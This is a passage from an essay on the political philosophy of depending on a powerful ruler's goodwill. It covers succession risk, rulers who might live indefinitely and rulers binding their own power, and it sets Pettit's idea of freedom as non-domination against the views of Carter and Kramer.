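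Because rulers die, a dependent population would have to be lucky with each new one. If nine out of ten rulers treated it decently, the chance of ten decent rulers in a row would be about 35 per cent. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom later writers admired as a philosopher, left the empire to his son Commodus, who became notorious for cruelty and for fighting as a gladiator. An heir who never had to win anyone's respect might also care less about it than the regime's founder did.

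People have also gained relief when bad rulers died. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors freed more than a million prisoners, though few of them were political prisoners. If medicine let rulers live indefinitely, people could no longer hope for a bad ruler to die. Those under a good ruler would not have to worry about her heirs, although she could still change her mind about how to treat them.

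A well-meaning ruler could reduce both risks by giving up some of her power while she still wanted to. She might grant her subjects land and machines that no successor could take back, or set up courts whose rulings her own forces would obey. Optimists about secure power doubt that a ruler would bind herself this way, because it would reduce her freedom. If they are right, her subjects would depend on her staying kind.

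### Living well at a ruler's pleasure

Philip Pettit, who helped develop the economic theory of esteem, is better known for arguing that people in this position are not free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another if he has the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master lets him. The slave still has to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offence. Pettit later wrote that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

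Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend an older view of freedom as the absence of interference, reply that the slave's freedom depends on how likely the master is to interfere. If the master almost certainly never will, the slave is nearly as free as anyone else. Pettit answers that, on their view, the slave could make himself freer by flattering his master into leaving him alone. Pettit finds this absurd because flattery may make the slave's life easier but does not reduce the master's power over him.

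His objection applies to people who rely on a ruler's wish for esteem. They would have to keep her pleased with herself and with them, perhaps for generations. They might teach their children never to criticise her, and might come to admire her partly because it was safer. Even if she gave them excellent schools and hospitals, they would have no right to them that they could enforce against her.

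One can accept Pettit's argument about freedom and still think that the schools and hospitals matter a great deal, because people also need food, medicine and safety. Equatorial Guinea and Oman both had autocratic rulers, but children died in Equatorial Guinea's clinics while others survived in Oman's. A mother whose child needs an operation has good reason to prefer a generous ruler to an indifferent one, even if she would be free under neither.
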